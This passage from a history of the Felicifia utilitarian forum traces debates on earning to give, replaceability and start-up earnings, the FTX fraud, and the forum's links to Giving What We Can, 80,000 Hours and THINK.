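Carey thought the figure was less impressive on reflection. Most start-ups never attract venture capital, so Carey guessed an average of $2 million across all of them. Working 80 or more hours a week for two years would then bring in $1 million a year, or $500,000 for each year's worth of normal hours, before subtracting what such clever and charismatic people would have earned anyway.

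Carey called these guesses amateurish, and the $2 million was probably too high even on Carey's own assumptions. If start-ups without venture capital earned their founders nothing, about a third of all start-ups would need venture capital for the average to reach $2 million, but Carey assumed that the "overwhelming majority" do not have it. If only one in 20 had it, the average would be $290,000, or about $72,500 for each year of normal hours, and a good software job might pay more. Tomasik had found studies in which entrepreneurs often had lower expected earnings than employees, though these grouped restaurant owners with the founders of technology companies. Ruairi asked what share of start-ups got venture capital, and nobody knew. Pat had not read the study behind the $5.8 million.

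Long odds alone do not rule out a career. When a member called redcarded jokingly recommended becoming a rock star, Carey guessed that a rock star might have 1,000 times the impact of other people but that the chance of becoming one was 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives an expected impact one tenth of an ordinary person's.

Tomasik suggested that utilitarians could remove the personal risk with an insurance fund. If eight people founded companies, and two made $23.2 million each while six made nothing, the two winners would pay everything into the fund and each of the eight would get $5.8 million. Arepo liked the idea because it might attract people who felt loosely utilitarian but were afraid of the risk. Tomasik saw that the fund would create moral hazard, because people who will be paid whether or not they succeed have less reason to try. This would be harmless only if all the members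 agreed about what to do with the money, and they still disagreed about bed nets, chickens and AI. Charities hardly need such a fund, since donations from many independent founders already average out. A smaller fund that covered failed founders' living costs would meet most of the need and tempt fewer people to stop working.

### Who would take the job instead?

Will MacAskill defended the argument as "professional philanthropy" in *Against the common-sense view of ethical careers* (2011), then put it in academic form in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). In his example, a graduate named Sophie can work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 and donate two-thirds of her salary. Either way she has $50,000 to live on, but her donations could pay two charity workers.

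MacAskill gave three further reasons for choosing the higher salary. Sophie can donate to the best charity she knows, even if she can't get a job there. This choice matters because the best health programmes in poor countries do about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. She can also redirect her donations if she learns that another cause is better, which is easier than changing careers. Finally, someone else would do the charity job if she didn't. If Sophie would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, her taking the job saves only one more life a week. But the person who would replace her in the lucrative job would probably donate very little.

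MacAskill combined these points into a conservative guess that Sophie would do 40 times as much good by donating as by taking the charity job. Her donations could fund two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half of what she would have achieved there would have happened anyway (2 × 10 × 2 = 40). The factor of ten matters most, because her advantage falls to four if she can get a job at the charity she would fund. If she is also so good that nobody could replace her, it falls to two. She should then do the charity work herself if she is more than twice as good as the people her money would hire.

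Replaceability is also more complicated than the example of ten lives and nine. On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik explained that the runner-up for Sophie's job may take a job at another charity, displacing someone else, and so on until the weakest candidate who would otherwise have been hired is left without a place. If that person would have saved five lives a week, Sophie adds five instead of one. More applicants can also push wages down a little, so charities can afford to hire more people.

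The people hired with a donation might otherwise have done useful work elsewhere. Tomasik imagined paying Bob to do work worth 1.3 units of good, when he would otherwise have done work worth 1.0 at another charity. That charity now hires Chris, who produces 0.6 and would have done nothing useful without the job. The donation therefore adds 0.9 units of good instead of 1.3. On these numbers giving still does a lot, but anyone who discounts Sophie's charity work because she is replaceable should also discount the work of the people she pays.

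Replaceability came up late in the *Utilitarian careers?* thread. WeAreNow asked about rising to a position at McDonald's with influence over farming practices. Tomasik thought an activist outside the company could do more, and warned that an executive might do harm by increasing sales more than their replacement would have. Near the end, Seb Farquhar, a volunteer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, pointed out that becoming a doctor does not add a whole doctor to the world.

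MacAskill also used replaceability to argue that it is often better to earn to give in a morally controversial job than in a harmless one that pays less. If Sophie turns down a job at an oil company, another engineer will take it and the company will probably emit as much carbon dioxide as before. If she takes it, she makes nobody worse off and her donations help other people. MacAskill excluded careers such as contract killing, but cited Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis to save Jewish lives and deliberately ran his factories inefficiently.

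The argument holds only if Sophie is no better than her replacement at the harmful part of the work. But an ambitious employee who wants the largest possible bonus to give away may well be better at it. Tomasik thought that whom an employer hired would affect the harm it did enough that people should avoid the worst industries.

MacAskill accepted that donors might burn out, fail to get a well-paid job or pick up their colleagues' selfish values. They could guard against the last risk by announcing their plans publicly, which would make backing out embarrassing, or by signing a legally binding deed.

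### A baseline, not the top recommendation

80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, made earning to give widely known from 2011 and now treats it as a baseline. According to its *Which careers help the most people?*, many people could save 100 lives or more this way, but most of its readers could do even more good by communicating ideas, doing research, working in government or building organisations. It recommends earning to give mainly to people who suit a high-paying career and do not fit the other paths well. It also makes an argument close to Carey's, that persuading two other people to earn to give does about twice as much good as doing it yourself.

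The organisation advises people not to take jobs that cause significant harm, however much they could donate. It also mentions Schindler, but draws nearly the opposite lesson from MacAskill's. It says the reader is "probably not Oskar Schindler" and should turn down a job that seems morally wrong even if the benefits appear to outweigh the harms.

Tomasik's views also changed. After four years at Microsoft, Tomasik left to do research full-time because too many questions about where to donate were still open. On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik estimated that private-sector pay might be 3 to 15 times charity pay, while the cost-effectiveness of donations could vary by a factor of 20 to 100. As in Ord's comparison of vaccines, the choice of charity can matter more than the amount given. One donor can also support several people who work on a problem directly, so most altruists should not be donors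 unless willing workers already far outnumber jobs. Anthis, for whom members had written their first replies, became a researcher in animal advocacy.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, the best-known person to earn to give, read Felicifia. According to the EA Forum, he visited regularly in the early 2010s and credited it with introducing him to effective altruism. He founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and at one point had tens of billions of dollars, which he intended to donate to causes such as preventing pandemics. But FTX had taken billions of dollars of its customers' deposits to bail out his hedge fund, and both companies collapsed in November 2022. *Contemporary Utilitarians*, a set of online profiles, records that a New York jury found him guilty of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and that he received a 25-year sentence the following March. McGreevy's *Convicted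 crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid to overturn 25 year* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) adds that he had applied for a presidential pardon that week.

MacAskill, who had mentored Sam Bankman-Fried, condemned the fraud at FTX. In a statement quoted in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022), he acknowledged that some of the goodwill towards FTX had come from its association with effective altruism, and wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed."

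Some effective altruists feared that utilitarianism or expected-value reasoning had encouraged Bankman-Fried's crimes, according to the EA Forum's *Sam Bankman-Fried*. His motives are uncertain, and he told an interviewer that effective altruism had been "mostly a front". Members of the careers thread had discussed ventures in which the founder might end up with nothing, but a fraud can also cost other people their savings. An expected-value calculation that leaves out customers' losses is wrong, however willing the donor is to take risks. Critics also blamed effective altruism's leaders for ignoring warnings about his conduct. Many early employees of Alameda, his trading firm, had left because they disagreed with his risk management and business ethics, but the wider community had not distanced itself from him.

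## How was Felicifia connected to the first effective altruist organisations?

Some of the people who debated charities and careers on Felicifia also founded or joined organisations that acted on the same ideas. Three of these organisations began between 2009 and 2012: the donors' society Giving What We Can, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and THINK, a network of student groups. Having members in common doesn't prove that an organisation took its ideas from the forum, and in some of the best-documented exchanges, ideas passed from the organisations to Felicifia.

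### A pledge from Oxford

The text by Toby Ord that Arepo posted in April 2009 included a draft of Giving What We Can's pledge. Members would publicly promise to give at least a tenth of their earnings, until they retired, to whichever organisations could do most to reduce poverty in the developing world. Ord thought a pledge made giving easier, because donors who had already fixed the amount for the year didn't have to agonise over each dinner out, and any overspending would only reduce what they had left for themselves. He also planned a stricter pledge to give away everything above a fixed income. He hoped that members would eventually give $500 million, a hundred times what he and his wife expected to give.

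Arepo expected the pledge to attract fewer people than Peter Singer's less demanding one. Giving What We Can launched that November with 23 members. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* lists its founders as Ord, his wife Bernadette Young, and Will MacAskill. It reports that 64 people joined in the first year and together pledged $21 million. That was about 4 per cent of what Ord hoped for.

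Felicifia gave the society some early publicity, but the plan did not come from Arepo's thread, since Ord based the text on a talk he was already giving in Oxford. The thread probably recruited few people at first, as it drew no replies until Hurford revived it in 2012. Hurford's forum signature later included a "Direct Influencer Scoreboard", which listed one vegetarian, two people who had given up meat on Mondays and two who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge. The signature doesn't show where Hurford met them.

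By 2011 Giving What We Can and Felicifia had several members in common. That October, Ruairi (2011) proposed a new organisation in *making a utilitarian charity*. Arepo replied that Giving What We Can already served a similar purpose, because almost all its core members seemed to be utilitarians. Utilitymonster, whose advice had shaped the careers thread, mentioned being one of the society's leaders. Another member, yboris, president of its chapter at Rutgers University in New Jersey, urged the others to join.

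### High Impact Careers

80,000 Hours began as High Impact Careers, which MacAskill and Ben Todd soft-launched in February 2011, according to the EA Forum. MacAskill appears on Felicifia as Will Crouch, his name at the time. In WeAreNow's careers thread, a member called LadyMorgana linked to a talk that MacAskill and Todd had recently given in Oxford for Giving What We Can, describing it as "very similar in structure to utilitymonster's post". LadyMorgana also posted the two men's email addresses for anyone who wanted advice.

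Utilitymonster had written that post near the start of the thread, probably about a year before the talk, so the speakers could have read it. But anyone listing ways to do good through work might divide them into earning, influence and research. Utilitymonster may also have discussed careers with MacAskill in person, so either could have influenced the other. An acknowledgement, or an unusual example that appears in both the post and the talk, would be better evidence of borrowing, but LadyMorgana mentioned neither.

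The speakers could also have found the idea of earning to give outside Felicifia. *Timeline of effective altruism* includes Peter Unger's 1996 book *Living High and Letting Die*, in which he praised academics who would leave for better-paid work in business and donate most of the extra money. When Arepo tentatively called the idea Tomasik's, Tomasik replied that it was "hardly my idea alone". He thought many people had come up with it independently, even within their own circles, and that one essay got cited more often than the others.

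There is much better evidence that High Impact Careers advised forum members. Gedusa, the philosophy student who wanted to fund work on existential risk, had spoken to MacAskill before asking the forum for advice. MacAskill seemed to approve of a plan to convert to law and offered an introduction to Carl Shulman, but said that the project's research was still under way. Carey thought members were all depending on MacAskill's project for "some hard evidence". Somebody at High Impact Careers had also pointed Pat to the study behind the $5.8 million average for start-up founders, the number that forum members examined most closely in the thread.

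Members questioned some of what they heard from Oxford. A Giving What We Can video put a high-earning lawyer's pay at 700,000, but Ruairi could find few estimates much above 100,000. Gedusa had found that British lawyers tended to earn between £60,000 and £100,000, with the very good ones earning more. The difference would matter to a student choosing law in order to donate.

High Impact Careers also looked for writers online. Pat's profile on Felicifia lists five posts in a thread called "High Impact Careers bloggers wanted". The project, later renamed 80,000 Hours, also recruited on LessWrong, a forum about rationality. When Larks recommended the project's blog there in *link 80 000 hours blog*, a team member called Ben, presumably Ben Todd, invited people to write similar articles. In another LessWrong discussion, *new website on careers for optimal philanthropy*, someone from the team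 explained the change of name and asked for criticism because the two communities seemed to share so many interests.

The name change explains why *Timeline of effective altruism* dates the founding of 80,000 Hours to October 2011, eight months after the soft launch. On Felicifia, members still wrote "High Impact Careers" in early November, but by the 28th Ruairi was asking how best to promote 80,000 Hours. Carey planned to donate to it, join it and help set up local branches. In June 2012 utilitymonster recommended it in Pat's thread as the best place to give, and disclosed an affiliation with its parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Arepo asked for utilitymonster's real name and wondered whether they had already met. Pat had also started a thread about giving to the Centre.

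### Should a charity call itself utilitarian?

Ruairi had wanted a charity that was more explicitly utilitarian than Giving What We Can. It would calculate which causes deserved money and hand out leaflets on utilitarianism that also covered factory farming, wild animals and existential risk. Utilitymonster thought the utilitarian label was too abstract and too specific to catch on, since people with other moral views might act in much the same way, for instance by giving away whatever they and their families did not need for a good life. Utilitymonster also thought the chance to do a lot of good would attract these people more than being told they were obliged to do it.

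Utilitymonster estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of Giving What We Can's members were interested in existential risk. Ruairi replied that an openly utilitarian group would produce more such people even if it were only a fifth of the size. For every 1,000 members of Giving What We Can, 100 to 150 would be interested, while the smaller group would have 200 if all its members were interested. Utilitymonster doubted that the group would reach a fifth of Giving What We Can's size, and Carey doubted that it would reach even 5 per cent, or 50 people for every 1,000. They were all guessing, but Ruairi's plan would work only if the group reached at least 10 to 15 per cent of Giving What We Can's size.

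Ruairi still thought it was a long way from saving lives in poor countries to caring about wild animals or AI. Utilitymonster answered that High Impact Careers should "talk about lives saved with their public face" and let its most committed members hear about existential risk. Utilitymonster was 80 per cent confident that this would eventually reduce existential risk more than a careers network devoted to the subject. The remark doesn't show that the project had adopted such a policy. But people who had joined to fight poverty could reasonably object if the leaders had other priorities and told only the most committed members.

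### Where the name came from

The name "effective altruism" also came from the Oxford organisations. In August 2011 the leaders of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours decided to put both under one charity, which would let them employ staff. *Timeline of effective altruism* bases its account on one that MacAskill published in 2014. The directors collected opinions on a name in November and held a vote on 5 December. MacAskill, Ord and the philosopher Nick Beckstead were among the voters, who numbered 17 according to the EA Forum. They chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" and did not plan to name a movement.

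Two of those voters, MacAskill and Ord, are on Anthis's list of active Felicifia members, but they were choosing a name for organisations they ran in Oxford. Anthis traces the phrase "effective altruism" back to at least 2003 and recalls competing names such as "high impact philanthropy" and "rational altruism". Jeff Kaufman was still asking what to call the movement in March 2012. The new name had caught on at Felicifia by June, when Pat wrote of "the effective-altruism and utilitarian communities" as two groups and Arepo shortened the first to "EA".

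### THINK

That same month, Anthis posted on Felicifia to announce a student network. Anthis had started it with Mark Lee of Leverage Research, an organisation founded the year before. At one point they called it the Strategic Altruism Network, because "effective altruism" was not yet the standard term, but they settled on The High Impact Network, or THINK. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours already had student groups, but Anthis describes THINK as the first network of such groups to focus explicitly on the emerging movement.

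Felicifia was more closely connected to THINK than to the two Oxford organisations, because Anthis had started out on the forum as a student asking for career advice. Seth Baum had also suggested a network of university groups in Ruairi's thread, eight months before the announcement. Baum wanted to reach students while they were choosing their subjects and internships, and thought Giving What We Can was well placed to organise the network. Anthis doesn't mention Baum's suggestion, and Lee brought in an organisation from outside the forum, so the idea for THINK may have come from elsewhere.

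THINK's staff attended the first Effective Altruism Summit, a week-long meeting that Leverage Research organised in the San Francisco Bay Area in the summer of 2013. THINK broke up within a couple of years of its launch, which Anthis attributes to student groups becoming more independent. In 2015 a separate project, the Local Effective Altruism Network, began helping people set up local groups.

### The move to Facebook

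Anthis dates the forum members' move to social media to around 2011 or 2012, but the forum still seems to have been busy late in 2012, judging by its post numbers. A post from July 2011 in *Timeline of Felicifia* is number 3,178. Pat's profile lists number 5,622, from mid-June 2012, and number 6,941, from a thread about GiveWell's new charities that Hurford started in November 2012. These numbers suggest that members wrote roughly 220 posts a month between July 2011 and June 2012 and about as many between June and November, though deleted spam may have used up some of the numbers.

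By then Felicifia had new competition. The Facebook group "Effective Altruists" started in November 2012, and according to Anthis, who co-moderated a Facebook group for several years, most of the online discussion was happening there by about 2014. Facebook suited people who wanted to share an article without writing much about it. For newcomers who cared about charity but not about utilitarianism, a group for effective altruists was also a more obvious place to go than a forum for utilitarians.

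Carey also helped create the Effective Altruism Forum, which ran on software based on LessWrong's, and published its welcome post on 10 September 2014. In the forum's first *Open Thread*, a user asked whether the Facebook discussions were supposed to move there, and worried that the format would discourage casual conversation. The next month Hurford announced that Felicifia was no longer accepting new users. The timing suggests that the new forum had made Felicifia less necessary, though the timeline gives no reason for the decision.

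### How the histories differ

According to Anthis, effective altruism formed between 2008 and 2012 as at least four overlapping communities converged. One was centred on the Singularity Institute and LessWrong, another on GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, a third on Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, and the fourth was Felicifia. The EA Forum's history gives Felicifia less prominence, mentioning it in a paragraph on the movement's philosophical precursors. *Timeline of effective altruism* records only Baum's 2006 site, and its editors list Felicifia among the subjects they still need to cover.

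Former members helped write much of this history. Anthis thanks Carey, Sasha Cooper and Peter Wildeford (formerly Hurford) for comments on a draft, and Carey later published comments on the finished essay. The edit log of the EA Forum's Felicifia entry shows changes by users called Arepo and Pablo. These people knew Felicifia well, but they also had reason to remember it as important. The EA Forum's history names the same sixteen former members as Anthis and lists the essay as further reading, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

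The histories also disagree about dates and founders. *Timeline of effective altruism* dates Giving What We Can's soft launch to February 2011, more than a year after the launch described on the EA Forum. The date probably belongs to High Impact Careers, which soft-launched that month. Anthis credits MacAskill and Ord with founding both Oxford organisations and leaves out Young and Todd.

The EA Forum dates Ord's text about the pledge to September 2007 and cites the Felicifia thread. But Arepo posted the text there in April 2009, and that forum did not exist in 2007. Ord may have written an earlier version, perhaps the Facebook note that Arepo remembered. Anthis dates LessWrong to 2006, when its predecessor Overcoming Bias began, but LessWrong opened in 2009, after Felicifia.

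Some people, including Anthis, have called themselves co-founders of effective altruism. Anthis now hesitates to use the title for anyone, because dozens of people were working full-time on research and community-building before 2012, and very few of the movement's ideas came from only one or a few thinkers. If pressed, Anthis would date the founding to 2008–2012, which includes the launch of Felicifia. According to the EA Forum, the movement took shape between 2009 and 2012, a period that begins with the launch of Giving What We Can.
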